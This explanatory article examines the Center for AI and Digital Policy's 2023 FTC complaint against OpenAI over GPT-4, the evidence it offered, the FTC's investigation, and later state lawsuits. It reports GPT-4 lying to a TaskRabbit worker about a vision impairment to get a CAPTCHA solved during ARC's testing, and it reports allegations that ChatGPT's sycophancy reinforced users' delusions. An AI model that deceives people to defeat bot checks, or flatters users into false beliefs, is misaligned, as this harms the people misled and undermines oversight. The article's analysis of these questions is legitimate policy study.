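# The Center for AI and Digital Policy's 2023 FTC complaint against OpenAI over GPT-4

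## What did the complaint ask for, and who filed it?

On March 30, 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit research organization in Washington, sent the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a 46-page complaint about OpenAI, the California company that makes ChatGPT. CAIDP argued that OpenAI had broken consumer protection law by putting GPT-4, then its newest language model, on the market. It asked the FTC to investigate the company and halt further commercial releases of GPT models. The complaint was a request to the agency rather than a lawsuit, and the FTC was free not to act on it. The FTC later investigated OpenAI but did not halt the releases.

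### The FTC and Section 5

CAIDP's complaint falls under the FTC's consumer protection mission, where the agency's broadest power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC (2025) sets out a separate legal test for each term. A practice is deceptive if what a company says, leaves out or does is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material to their decisions. A practice is unfair, even if the company tells its customers the truth, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

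By 2023 the FTC had been telling companies for several years how it thought Section 5 applied to AI, mostly in reports and business blog posts. In one from April 2020, the head of its consumer protection bureau wrote that AI tools should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound, while fostering accountability." CAIDP argued that GPT-4 met none of these standards.

GPT-4 was about two weeks old at the time. It is a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to write responses to prompts. Paying customers could use it through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had launched in November 2022. Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored highly on many academic tests and solved tricky questions that earlier systems could not, but still made trivial logical mistakes and sometimes invented facts.

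CAIDP's complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), also lists prices for one version of GPT-4, which cost 6 cents per thousand tokens (fragments of words) of prompt and 12 cents per thousand tokens of output. It notes that OpenAI was adding plugins, eleven at first, for tasks such as booking flights and ordering food, and it includes a screenshot of OpenAI's website showing its "Products". These details mattered because Section 5 reaches only conduct in or affecting commerce, so CAIDP had to show that GPT-4 was something OpenAI sold and not just a piece of research.

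### CAIDP, Rotenberg and Hickok

CAIDP trains people in AI policy and advises governments and international bodies. It also publishes *AI and Democratic Values*, a comparative review whose April 2023 edition covered 75 countries. Marc Rotenberg, CAIDP's founder and president, signed the complaint as general counsel. Merve Hickok, its chair and research director, signed second, followed by four research fellows and assistants.

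Both leaders were already pressing for federal AI rules that month. On March 6 *The New York Times* printed a letter in which they argued that the task was now to establish safeguards rather than to educate lawmakers about AI. Two days later Hickok testified at a House hearing on whether the country was ready for a technological revolution. She said it was not, because it lacked the necessary guardrails, laws, public education and government expertise.

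Reuters' *US advocacy group asks FTC to stop new OpenAI GPT releases* (2023) called Rotenberg "a veteran privacy advocate." He had sent complaints to the FTC for years as president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another Washington nonprofit. According to EPIC (2017), it began an international campaign for "algorithmic transparency" in 2015, and Rotenberg called knowledge of the algorithm "a fundamental human right" in a speech to UNESCO that year.

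EPIC's most successful complaints were about privacy at very large companies. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Trust in Trustworthiness Ratings*, credited EPIC with complaints that led to FTC enforcement involving Facebook, Snapchat, Google and WhatsApp. One of the Facebook complaints, from April 2018, objected to Facebook scanning users' photos for facial matches without the consent of the people in them. According to a later EPIC filing, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the FTC found Facebook's use of facial recognition deceptive in July 2019. EPIC (2019) said only that its complaint "contributed to" that year's settlement. It is hard to say how much, because Facebook was already under a 2011 consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts binding FTC terms, so the agency had its own reasons to watch the company.

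Two complaints about algorithms were less successful. In May 2017 EPIC asked the FTC to investigate Universal Tennis, which rated young athletes with a secret, proprietary formula. More than a year later EPIC (2018) was still calling on the agency to act on its "repeated complaints". In November 2019 EPIC filed a complaint against HireVue, which sold software that assessed job applicants partly by analyzing their faces. EPIC alleged that HireVue falsely denied using facial recognition and that its methods were opaque and unproven. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it would drop facial analysis. EPIC (2021) presented this as a result of its complaint, though it also reported that the company had acknowledged a public outcry. HireVue made the change without an FTC order. In April 2023 CAIDP wrote that the FTC had failed to act on several pending complaints about commercial AI. The filing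 against OpenAI had more in common with these complaints than with the Facebook case, and Rotenberg must have known that its odds were poor.

Filing the complaint also gave CAIDP no power to make the FTC act. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), anyone may ask the FTC to investigate a company by sending a signed statement of the alleged violation, and no special form is needed. The sender does not become a party to any proceeding that results. The rules do not require the FTC to reply to such complaints, and because its investigations are generally nonpublic, a complainant may not even learn that one has begun. Petitions for new rules are a partial exception. The FTC previously had no obligation to respond to these either, but it changed its procedures for them in September 2021.

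### March 2023

The complaint reached the FTC one day after a much more famous document became public, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Rotenberg. The complaint came too soon after the letter to have been a follow-up.

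In a public letter dated March 20, Hickok and Rotenberg said CAIDP would file a complaint "this week" and ask the FTC for a moratorium on further commercial versions of GPT until appropriate safeguards existed. They wrote that they wanted the agency to "hit the pause button". CAIDP reproduces the letter on its case page, *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), which also lists a March 19 CAIDP presentation titled "Hitting the Pause Button: A Moratorium for Generative AI". CAIDP filed the complaint ten days after the letter.

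The pause letter is dated March 22, 2023, but the public first saw it a week later. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out of control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reported that it came out on Wednesday, March 29, and *FLI open letter*, a forum post by Stein-Perlman (2023) that links to it, is time-stamped in the early hours of that day. CAIDP's announcement came before both dates. *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023), a *Fortune* report from the day of the filing, supports CAIDP's own chronology, noting that the group had signaled its intention ten days earlier.

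CAIDP opened the complaint's section on why the FTC should act with two quotations from the letter and a long list of its signatories, including Rotenberg. CAIDP had already decided to file, and used the letter as late supporting material. The FTC may have influenced the timing more than the letter did. In a March 20 blog post on chatbots and deepfakes, VentureBeat reported, the FTC told companies to take "all reasonable precautions" before releasing a tool that could deceive people. CAIDP also quoted that post in the complaint.

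On the day CAIDP filed its complaint, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) cited it in *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023) and called on EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots. RTÉ reported that BEUC followed up in April with letters to the European networks of consumer safety and consumer protection authorities.

### The relief CAIDP requested

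CAIDP set out what it wanted in the last two numbered paragraphs of the complaint. In paragraph 167 it asked the FTC to open an investigation and to find that the commercial release of GPT-4 violated Section 5, the FTC's guidance to businesses, and emerging norms for the governance of AI. Paragraph 168 contains the remedies. CAIDP urged the FTC to:

- halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI;
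- require independent assessment of GPT products before any future deployment;
- require compliance with the FTC's AI guidance before further deployment;
- require independent assessment throughout the life of the product;
- set up a public system for reporting incidents with GPT-4, like the one the FTC runs for consumer fraud;
- begin a rulemaking to establish baseline standards for generative AI products.

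A final item asked for any other relief the FTC thought appropriate.

The first of these requests is the one that made the news, but its scope is unclear. CAIDP used "GPT" to mean the whole family of models, yet its opening summary asked the FTC only to stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. The title of its press release referred to suspending "further sale" of products such as GPT-4, which suggests taking the existing model off the market. Rotenberg described the request more narrowly. In *OpenAI targeted in FTC complaint urging halt of GPT rollouts*, a Bloomberg story, Birnbaum and Ludlow quoted him as wanting the FTC to "prevent further releases of GPT until adequate safeguards are available." Under that version, OpenAI could have kept selling the existing GPT-4 but could not have released a successor. This is probably what CAIDP meant, since it matches the letter of March 20, but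 the FTC would have had to decide which version applied before writing any order.

CAIDP also set no end date for the halt. Under its next two requests, OpenAI could deploy again once an independent party had assessed the product and the company complied with the guidance. CAIDP did not specify who would do the assessment or what would count as passing. Of its requests, only the rulemaking would have applied to OpenAI's competitors.

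### How the complaint differed from the pause letter

Press reports tended to conflate the two documents, and both did ask for a pause of some kind. The letter asked all AI laboratories to voluntarily stop *training* systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. It called on governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories did not act quickly. CAIDP's complaint instead asked the FTC to stop *deployment* by one company, OpenAI, until safeguards were in place.

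The letter and the complaint would have had different practical effects. If every laboratory had honored the letter, OpenAI could still have sold GPT-4 and added plugins to it. If the FTC had granted CAIDP's request, OpenAI could not have sold a successor, but it could have started training one immediately, and Google would not have been affected. Honoring the letter may have required little change from OpenAI at the end of March, since a spokesperson told Wired that the company was not training GPT-5 at the time.

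The letter and the complaint also made different arguments. Part of the letter concerns machines that might one day outnumber and replace people. CAIDP conceded in the complaint that existential risk lay outside the FTC's legal authority, gave it a few paragraphs, and spent most of its pages on bias, privacy, deception and similar harms to consumers. Rotenberg evidently thought the complaint was more workable, telling Bloomberg that "what we need is a practical solution" and that the FTC could provide it. He had a point, since the complaint named an agency and a statute. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told GBH that a pause was a good idea but that the letter was vague and did not take the regulatory problems seriously.

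The complaint did not describe the letter accurately, however. In paragraph 119, CAIDP wrote that leading AI experts had called for a suspension of "the further deployment of LLMs, such as GPT-4" (LLMs are large language models), and that this was "precisely the focus of this Complaint". The letter had asked for a pause on training, not deployment. CAIDP quoted that request in the next paragraph but repeated the mistake in paragraph 123. It thus attributed a demand to more than a thousand signatories who had not made it, at least one of whom seems to have wanted something close to the opposite. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who signed the letter, told Wired that it was worth getting some experience of how the current models "can be used and misused" before anyone raced to build the next one. That experience would be hard to get if the current models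 could not be deployed.

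## What did the complaint say was wrong with GPT-4, and did its evidence hold?

CAIDP made its case against GPT-4 in paragraphs 39 to 118 of the complaint, under eight headings. The table gives each heading's main allegation, the strongest evidence CAIDP offered for it, and the product that the evidence was about.

| Heading | Main allegation | Strongest evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | GPT-4 reproduces harmful stereotypes | OpenAI's own test findings | GPT-4 |
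| Children's safety | Chatbots give children dangerous advice, and OpenAI described no safeguards for them | A senator's letter about researchers who posed as a 13-year-old | Snapchat's My AI |
| Consumer protection | Chatbots could give bad financial advice or steer purchases | Questions BEUC raised on Twitter | ChatGPT |
| Cybersecurity | GPT-4 helps criminals write malware and phishing emails | A security firm's report that criminals were already doing so | ChatGPT |
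| Deception | GPT-4 states falsehoods persuasively | OpenAI's admission that the model's errors had become more convincing | GPT-4 |
| Privacy | OpenAI mishandles personal data | The exposure of users' chat histories in March 2023 | ChatGPT |
| Transparency | OpenAI hid how it built GPT-4 | OpenAI's stated refusal to give details | GPT-4 |
| Public safety | OpenAI released GPT-4 despite unpredictable behavior and a race between companies | Forecasts, commissioned by OpenAI, that a delay would ease the race | GPT-4 |

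All the table's evidence about GPT-4 came from OpenAI. Outsiders had published little about such a new model, so CAIDP relied on two documents OpenAI released at launch. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mainly covers the model's scores on exams and benchmarks. The *GPT-4 System Card* gives OpenAI's account of the model's risks, tests and safeguards.

### Quoting OpenAI against itself

CAIDP usually quoted a risk that OpenAI had described, then argued that the company sold GPT-4 anyway, "with full knowledge of these risks." On bias, for example, CAIDP quoted OpenAI's warning in the system card that GPT-4 could reproduce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations for certain marginalized groups" (paragraph 44). It added an OpenAI blog post admitting that the company's model would sometimes "exhibit biased behavior" (paragraph 45), and concluded that OpenAI had released GPT-4 commercially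 despite knowing the risks (paragraph 46). To connect this to the law, CAIDP listed areas where consumer protection law prohibits bias, including credit, employment and housing, and quoted 2021 FTC guidance that told companies to test their algorithms for discrimination. It then asked the FTC to find that the release violated Section 5.

This argument has a gap, because the laws CAIDP listed mostly govern decisions, such as who gets a loan or an apartment, while OpenAI's finding was about what GPT-4 writes. OpenAI said in the system card that it had concentrated on stereotypes rather than on how the model might affect the allocation of opportunities. Its usage policy, which CAIDP quoted at length, prohibited automated decisions about eligibility for credit or employment. CAIDP dismissed the policy as a disclaimer and quoted the FTC's view that safeguards should be "durable, built-in features".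 That criticism is reasonable, but CAIDP did not name a lender or employer that was using GPT-4 to make such decisions.

CAIDP also quoted selectively. In paragraph 68 it cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 continued a trend toward cheaper cyberattacks, but left out the first half of the sentence, where OpenAI said the model's cybersecurity capabilities were "not vastly superior to previous generations". It also didn't mention that outside experts had found GPT-4 poor at building exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. In paragraph 83 it wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged GPT-4 "will generate" material intended to mislead, but OpenAI had described only a risk that people would use the model that way.

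CAIDP conceded in one sentence that OpenAI's safeguards prevented some misuse, but left out their measured effects. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for prohibited content, and scored 19 and 29 percentage points higher on two internal tests of avoiding made-up facts. The FTC had reason to treat a company's own figures with caution, but CAIDP relied on the same OpenAI document for its account of the risks.

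The method worked best under the public safety heading. OpenAI had worried that releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI companies and lower safety standards, so it recruited expert forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect. OpenAI, which had already spent six months on safety work, went ahead with the release. This is the closest CAIDP came to showing that the company knew of a specific precaution and declined it. However, the predicted harm was a faster race between AI companies, not a direct injury to consumers. CAIDP recognized a similar limit in paragraph 116, in its concession about existential risk.

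### False answers and false claims

The complaint's most original argument, in paragraphs 71 to 87, concerns a chatbot's false statements, which people usually call "hallucinations". CAIDP argued that, for the FTC's purposes, they "should best be understood as 'deception.'" It took the idea from a 2021 paper by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who suggested the word for cases where a language model's output "causes a false belief in a user".

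CAIDP had good evidence that GPT-4 could cause false beliefs. OpenAI had written that the model tended to "double-down on incorrect information", often more convincingly than earlier models. It had also explained that greater accuracy could make the problem worse, because users who find a model reliable on subjects they know may come to trust it on subjects they don't.

But the DeepMind researchers were describing an effect on the user, while the FTC's test for deception concerns what a company has represented, left out or done. If GPT-4 gives someone the wrong deadline for a tax return, that person has a false belief about taxes, but OpenAI has not necessarily misled them about GPT-4. If OpenAI had advertised the model's tax advice as reliable, it would have made a false claim about its product. CAIDP itself quoted the FTC calling false or unsubstantiated claims about what AI products can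 do its "bread and butter".

Little of the section concerns claims of that kind. The clearest example is paragraph 78, which cites the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argued that OpenAI's test results were misleading because the company might have tested GPT-4 on material from its training data. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, so an inflated score could have misled buyers. But OpenAI had also said that, to check for this problem, it rescored each exam without the questions GPT-4 had seen in training and reported the lower score. Narayanan and Kapoor considered OpenAI's precautions inadequate. CAIDP repeated their conclusion without explaining it or showing that any particular score was wrong.

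Paragraph 77 also concerns OpenAI's own conduct. It cites Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, who objected that ChatGPT displayed three dots while composing a reply, as if a person were typing. OpenAI chose to present the product this way, so the dots fit the FTC's idea of deception better than a wrong answer does, but CAIDP's only evidence that they misled anyone was his opinion.

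Much of the remaining evidence is commentary, including an essay co-written by the linguist Noam Chomsky, or concerns people who might use GPT-4 to deceive others. In one incident, GPT-4 itself lied to a person. During a test before its release, it told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. But the worker was not an OpenAI customer, and the lie had nothing to do with selling GPT-4.

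CAIDP could have argued more forcefully that OpenAI misled users by leaving out information they needed. OpenAI knew that GPT-4's errors were becoming harder to spot, and ChatGPT users saw fluent answers rather than the long technical document about the model's faults. But OpenAI had also published plainer warnings, including one CAIDP quoted from the company's blog, that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers." To argue that the warnings failed, CAIDP needed evidence of what ordinary users understood, and it had no survey or consumer complaints.

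### Evidence about other products

CAIDP sometimes presented evidence about ChatGPT as if it concerned GPT-4. In paragraph 67, it wrote that "GPT-4 allows cybercriminals to develop malware", citing a report by the security firm Check Point Research, which had found criminals using OpenAI's tools to do this. The report was published in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. The claim in paragraph 65 that OpenAI gathers trade secrets "through GPT-4" rests on press reports, also from January, that an Amazon lawyer had warned staff about ChatGPT. On radicalization, CAIDP cited a 2020 study of GPT-3.

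Evidence about older models was still relevant. OpenAI said in the system card that GPT-4 shared many limitations of earlier language models, so it was reasonable to expect similar problems. But CAIDP should have told the FTC that it was extrapolating.

The section on children has the same weakness. Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado had written to OpenAI and other companies about Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. Researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl had received suggestions from it on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. CAIDP reported no comparable test of GPT-4. Its narrower allegation, that OpenAI had given no details of any safety checks for children, is better supported. OpenAI listed twelve risks it had explored and thirteen main fields from which it drew outside testers, and neither list included child safety.

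CAIDP devoted much of its privacy argument to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law that the FTC does not enforce. It concluded that OpenAI "appears to be entirely unaware of the GDPR", though two paragraphs earlier it had quoted OpenAI's terms of use, which mentioned the law by name. The privacy concern was more serious than this suggests. According to the law firm O'Melveny's summary, *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023), Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI the day after the filing to stop collecting Italian users' data, alleging that the company lacked legal justification.

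### The chat-history leak

The complaint's clearest case of harm to actual customers takes up only two sentences. In paragraph 99, CAIDP wrote that OpenAI had shown users' private chat histories to other users and had to suspend the feature.

OpenAI had already published a fuller account. On March 20, 2023, a change to its servers triggered a bug in redis-py, an open-source library it used to fetch stored user data. When the system canceled a request at the wrong moment, the data meant for that request could go to another user. Some users saw the titles of another person's chats and possibly the first message of a new chat.

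The bug may also have exposed payment details for 1.2% of the paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiration dates of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed very few people's data had reached a stranger. It took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and contacted the affected users.

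CAIDP did not mention the payment details, which were probably the best evidence of consumer injury it had. The incident gave less support to its case against the model, because the fault lay in ordinary web software and could have happened with any language model running ChatGPT.

### Did anyone independent assess GPT-4?

CAIDP told the FTC in the first paragraph of its complaint that "no independent assessment was undertaken prior to deployment." But according to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to look for faults in the model, a practice known as red teaming. It engaged more than 50 in all, from fields including fairness, cybersecurity, nuclear risks and healthcare.

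OpenAI also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside research group, early access to GPT-4. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. CAIDP mentioned neither the red team nor ARC. It cited a *New York Post* article for the CAPTCHA story without explaining that the story came from ARC's testing.

CAIDP's best reply is that testers chosen by OpenAI are not independent, and parts of the complaint suggest that CAIDP meant a stricter standard. In paragraph 89, it objected that neither a privacy agency nor the FTC had assessed GPT-4's privacy risks. Elsewhere it quoted FTC guidance recommending that companies publish independent audits and open their data or source code to outside inspection. OpenAI's red teaming fell well short of that, since the company picked the testers and acknowledged that its selection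 introduced biases.

The experts had worked on early versions and precursors of the model that went on sale. ARC never had the final version and could not fine-tune (further train) the ones it received for the task. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a "reliable judgement" of these risks. In the technical report, OpenAI said it was "committed to independent auditing" and had shared some "initial steps and ideas", which implies a full audit had yet to happen.

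CAIDP was therefore right that GPT-4 had not had an independent audit, but its sentence was misleading, because an FTC commissioner who read only the complaint would have thought that no outsider had tested the model. CAIDP could have said that nobody independent of OpenAI had examined the version on sale, which is consistent with the system card and would have been nearly as damaging.

The allegation about transparency needed no such correction. OpenAI said it would not disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. CAIDP quoted the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who said that without this information outsiders could not reproduce results or predict harms. O'Melveny thought it noteworthy that CAIDP faulted OpenAI's transparency while quoting so extensively from its reports, but a company can disclose a model's faults without disclosing how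 it made the model. It is less clear what rule OpenAI had broken, because the FTC guidance that CAIDP cited only advised companies to "think about ways to embrace transparency".

### The state lawsuits of 2026

Named cases now illustrate some of the concerns that CAIDP could barely document in 2023. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died in 2025 after the chatbot allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a supplement, with Xanax. The filing also covers harm from false answers, including a California lawyer's $10,000 fine for relying on court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

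Eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that the states accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, in violation of state consumer protection laws. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

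The states still have to prove these allegations. The deaths Florida describes also happened well after March 2023, and after OpenAI had released several newer models, so they cannot show that GPT-4 was injuring people when CAIDP filed.

The Florida Attorney General makes the kind of claim that CAIDP mostly lacked, by comparing the promises in OpenAI's marketing with evidence of errors. That marketing includes Altman's description of a later model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a farm. The state also alleges that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

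The eight states also make an argument that is missing from CAIDP's complaint. They say OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and that it then reinforced their delusions, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). By then this was a common worry among state officials. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reported that 42 attorneys general had urged technology companies a month earlier to guard against "sycophancy and delusional outputs". CAIDP could have raised the issue in 2023, because a footnote in OpenAI's system card, which CAIDP did not quote, warned that models tend to repeat a user's preferred answer and that this can worsen as models get larger.

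## What did OpenAI and the FTC do in response?

OpenAI does not seem to have responded publicly to the complaint. Its closest reply was *Our approach to AI safety*, a post it published on April 5, 2023, six days after the filing. OpenAI did not mention CAIDP in the post but covered some of the same subjects. It said that users had to be at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's approval, and that it removed personal information from its training data "where feasible". Italy's order against the company, issued five days before the post, was probably the more pressing reason for it.

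OpenAI also wrote that powerful AI systems should undergo rigorous safety evaluations and that regulation was needed to ensure this. Sam Altman went further at a Senate hearing on May 16, suggesting that a new agency license the most capable models and that independent experts audit them. CAIDP also wanted independent assessments, but it was asking an existing agency, the FTC, to act on a product already on sale.

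The FTC was just as quiet. At one of the agency's open meetings on May 18, Christabel Randolph, a CAIDP fellow, asked the commissioners whether the FTC had opened an investigation and, if not, whether it would. "To date, we have not even received an acknowledgement," she said of the complaint, according to the transcript CAIDP quotes. The agency's rules did not require it to tell her, but it could make exceptions to its usual secrecy. Randolph pointed out that it had announced its investigation of Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

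CAIDP filed a supplement to its complaint on July 10, reporting that regulators in nine countries, including Italy, Canada and Japan, had begun investigations or legal proceedings against OpenAI. It also added a section on risks to democracy and quoted FTC commissioners who had promised to protect consumers from AI. Rotenberg complained that the FTC had "yet to acknowledge the first complaint" while other countries acted swiftly.

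### The leaked demand

Three days later, *The Washington Post* reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and published a redacted copy of the civil investigative demand (CID) the agency had sent the company that week. Like a subpoena, a CID requires the recipient to provide documents and answers, and the FTC can issue one before it charges anyone. The 20-page demand, FTC File No. 232-3044, contained 49 numbered questions and 17 requests for documents.

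The FTC said it was investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices involving privacy or data security, or in relation to "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm". Both subjects fall under Section 5, which CAIDP had invoked.

Many of the questions concerned training data. According to *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the FTC asked whether OpenAI had scraped its data from websites or bought it from third parties, how it had vetted the data, and what it did to remove personal information. The firm thought the agency might be considering a theory called inconsistent secondary use, under which a company can break the law by using personal information for a different purpose than people disclosed it for, even if they posted it publicly. For example, someone who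 posts about an illness on a social network has not necessarily agreed to have the post used to train a chatbot. A case based on this theory could have affected every company that trains language models on web pages.

The FTC asked OpenAI about complaints that its models had said false, misleading, disparaging or harmful things about real people, and what the company had done about them. ArentFox Schiff took these questions to be about unfairness. Unfairness fits better than CAIDP's argument that a hallucination is itself a deception, because a person whom ChatGPT falsely describes as a criminal may never have used the product and has no practical way to avoid the injury.

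The agency also asked about complaints of specific "safety challenges", a term from OpenAI's system card that covers risks including disinformation, weapons and users' overreliance on the model. The FTC requested copies of all advertisements for OpenAI's language models and asked how the company conveyed their capabilities, accuracy and reliability. ArentFox Schiff noted that the answers could help the FTC learn about a new technology and find any conflict between what OpenAI knew and what it told the public.

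CAIDP's evidence did not establish whether users understood OpenAI's warnings. One FTC request addressed this gap. The *Post* reported that the agency asked for any research or surveys on how well consumers understood "the accuracy or reliability of outputs" from OpenAI's tools.

The security questions were more routine for an agency that had brought scores of data security cases. The FTC asked how many users the March 2023 chat-history bug had affected, what information it had exposed and how OpenAI had responded. It also asked about prompt injection, where someone writes text that gets a model to ignore its instructions, and how OpenAI checked the plugins and outside software that connected to its models.

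Altman replied on Twitter the same day. He called it "very disappointing to see the FTC's request start with a leak", which he said did not help build trust. But he promised to work with the agency and said OpenAI was confident that it followed the law. He added that the company had spent years on safety research before GPT-4 and designed its systems to learn about the world rather than private individuals.

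He had some reason to object. ArentFox Schiff called the leak "extraordinary", since outsiders rarely learn of an FTC investigation before the agency closes it or takes action. Who leaked the document is not publicly known. CAIDP learned from the leak what Randolph had been unable to find out from the commissioners.

### Did the complaint cause the investigation?

CAIDP soon took credit for the investigation. It announced in a headline that the investigation had followed its complaint, and wrote that the demand "closely traces the main issues and concerns" in the complaint and the July supplement. In November it called the inquiry "the investigation CAIDP requested".

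The original complaint could have had some influence on the FTC's questions. The FTC had had it for 15 weeks, and the complaint and the questions share several subjects, including privacy, false answers, and the risks OpenAI described in its system card. The supplement is much less likely to have had an influence, because FTC staff would have had three days at most to read it, draft 20 pages of questions and get them approved.

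The overlap in subjects is weak evidence of CAIDP's influence, however, because the FTC could have chosen the same subjects without CAIDP's complaint. The system card was public, and the agency had begun warning chatbot companies about deception before the complaint. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, had argued in *The New York Times* in early May that existing law applied to AI. The questions about scraping also came soon after class actions that accused companies of violating privacy law by scraping data to train language models.

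The FTC's second subject included reputational harm, which CAIDP had barely raised. The FTC more likely took this from the news that spring than from the complaint. In April, the *Post* reported that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against Jonathan Turley, a law professor. In June, a radio host, Mark Walters, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely connected him with embezzlement. Khan told a House hearing on the day of the leak that the agency had heard about "libel, defamatory statements, flatly untrue things".

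The questions about the chat-history bug also suggest that the FTC had done its own research, because they covered payment information, which CAIDP had left out. CAIDP discussed children's safety under a separate heading, but the subject does not appear in ArentFox Schiff's summary of the demand.

The complaint may still have helped. It gave FTC staff a convenient collection of OpenAI's admissions, and it may have made the commissioners more willing to approve an investigation. But CAIDP has not shown that the complaint helped in either way, and on July 10 the group did not know that an investigation existed. Only the FTC's internal records could settle the question, and the FTC has released nothing that does. The complaint cannot have been the cause if staff opened the file before March 30, but CAIDP would be largely right if they opened it in April and cited the complaint as their reason.

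### What happened to the 2023 matter

In November 2023, CAIDP filed a 37-page second supplement covering enforcement by agencies abroad, new problems with ChatGPT, and commitments that CAIDP said OpenAI had failed to keep. In a letter to Khan, CAIDP also quoted President Biden's new executive order on AI, in which he promised to enforce existing consumer protection laws. CAIDP now mainly urged the FTC to "move forward the investigation" and order safeguards for ChatGPT, though it still quoted its original request to stop further releases of GPT-4.

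OpenAI meanwhile continued to release new models. It announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and more capable version of GPT-4, about a week before CAIDP filed the second supplement. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Neither OpenAI nor the FTC has said that the investigation delayed any of these releases.

EPIC, the organization Rotenberg used to run, filed a separate FTC complaint about OpenAI in October 2024. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, replaced Khan as chair in January 2025, and the new administration was wary of anything that might slow American AI companies.

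In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan threatened the OpenAI investigation by calling for a review of all FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to make sure they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". The plan did not name OpenAI, but the review covered its investigation, which began in 2023, and a theory such as inconsistent secondary use would have been an obvious one to object to. The plan also called for a review of existing FTC orders, which led the FTC to set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews, in December 2025. The FTC has not said what its review of investigations concluded about OpenAI.

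In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to OpenAI, Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, Snap and xAI. A 6(b) order compels a company to provide information for an industry study and is not tied to a specific enforcement case. The FTC asked how the companies tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, how they made money from users' engagement, and what they told parents about the risks. It sent the orders about two weeks after the parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old mentioned in Florida's later complaint, sued OpenAI over his death. Children's safety had been one of the weaker parts of CAIDP's 2023 complaint, but the FTC now had much better reasons to ask about it.

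No charge, consent order or closing letter from the 2023 investigation is public, so its outcome is unknown. The investigation may still be open, or the FTC may have dropped it years ago, after receiving OpenAI's answers or during the 2025 review, without telling CAIDP or anyone else. Many FTC investigations end without enforcement, as ArentFox Schiff pointed out at the time, and the agency only sometimes publishes a letter when it closes one.

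### The 2026 investigation

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI again, this time along with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and other AI companies. The *New York Post* had reported the investigation that morning. According to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), an agency spokesperson would not comment beyond confirming the investigation. The FTC had not given CAIDP such a confirmation in 2023.

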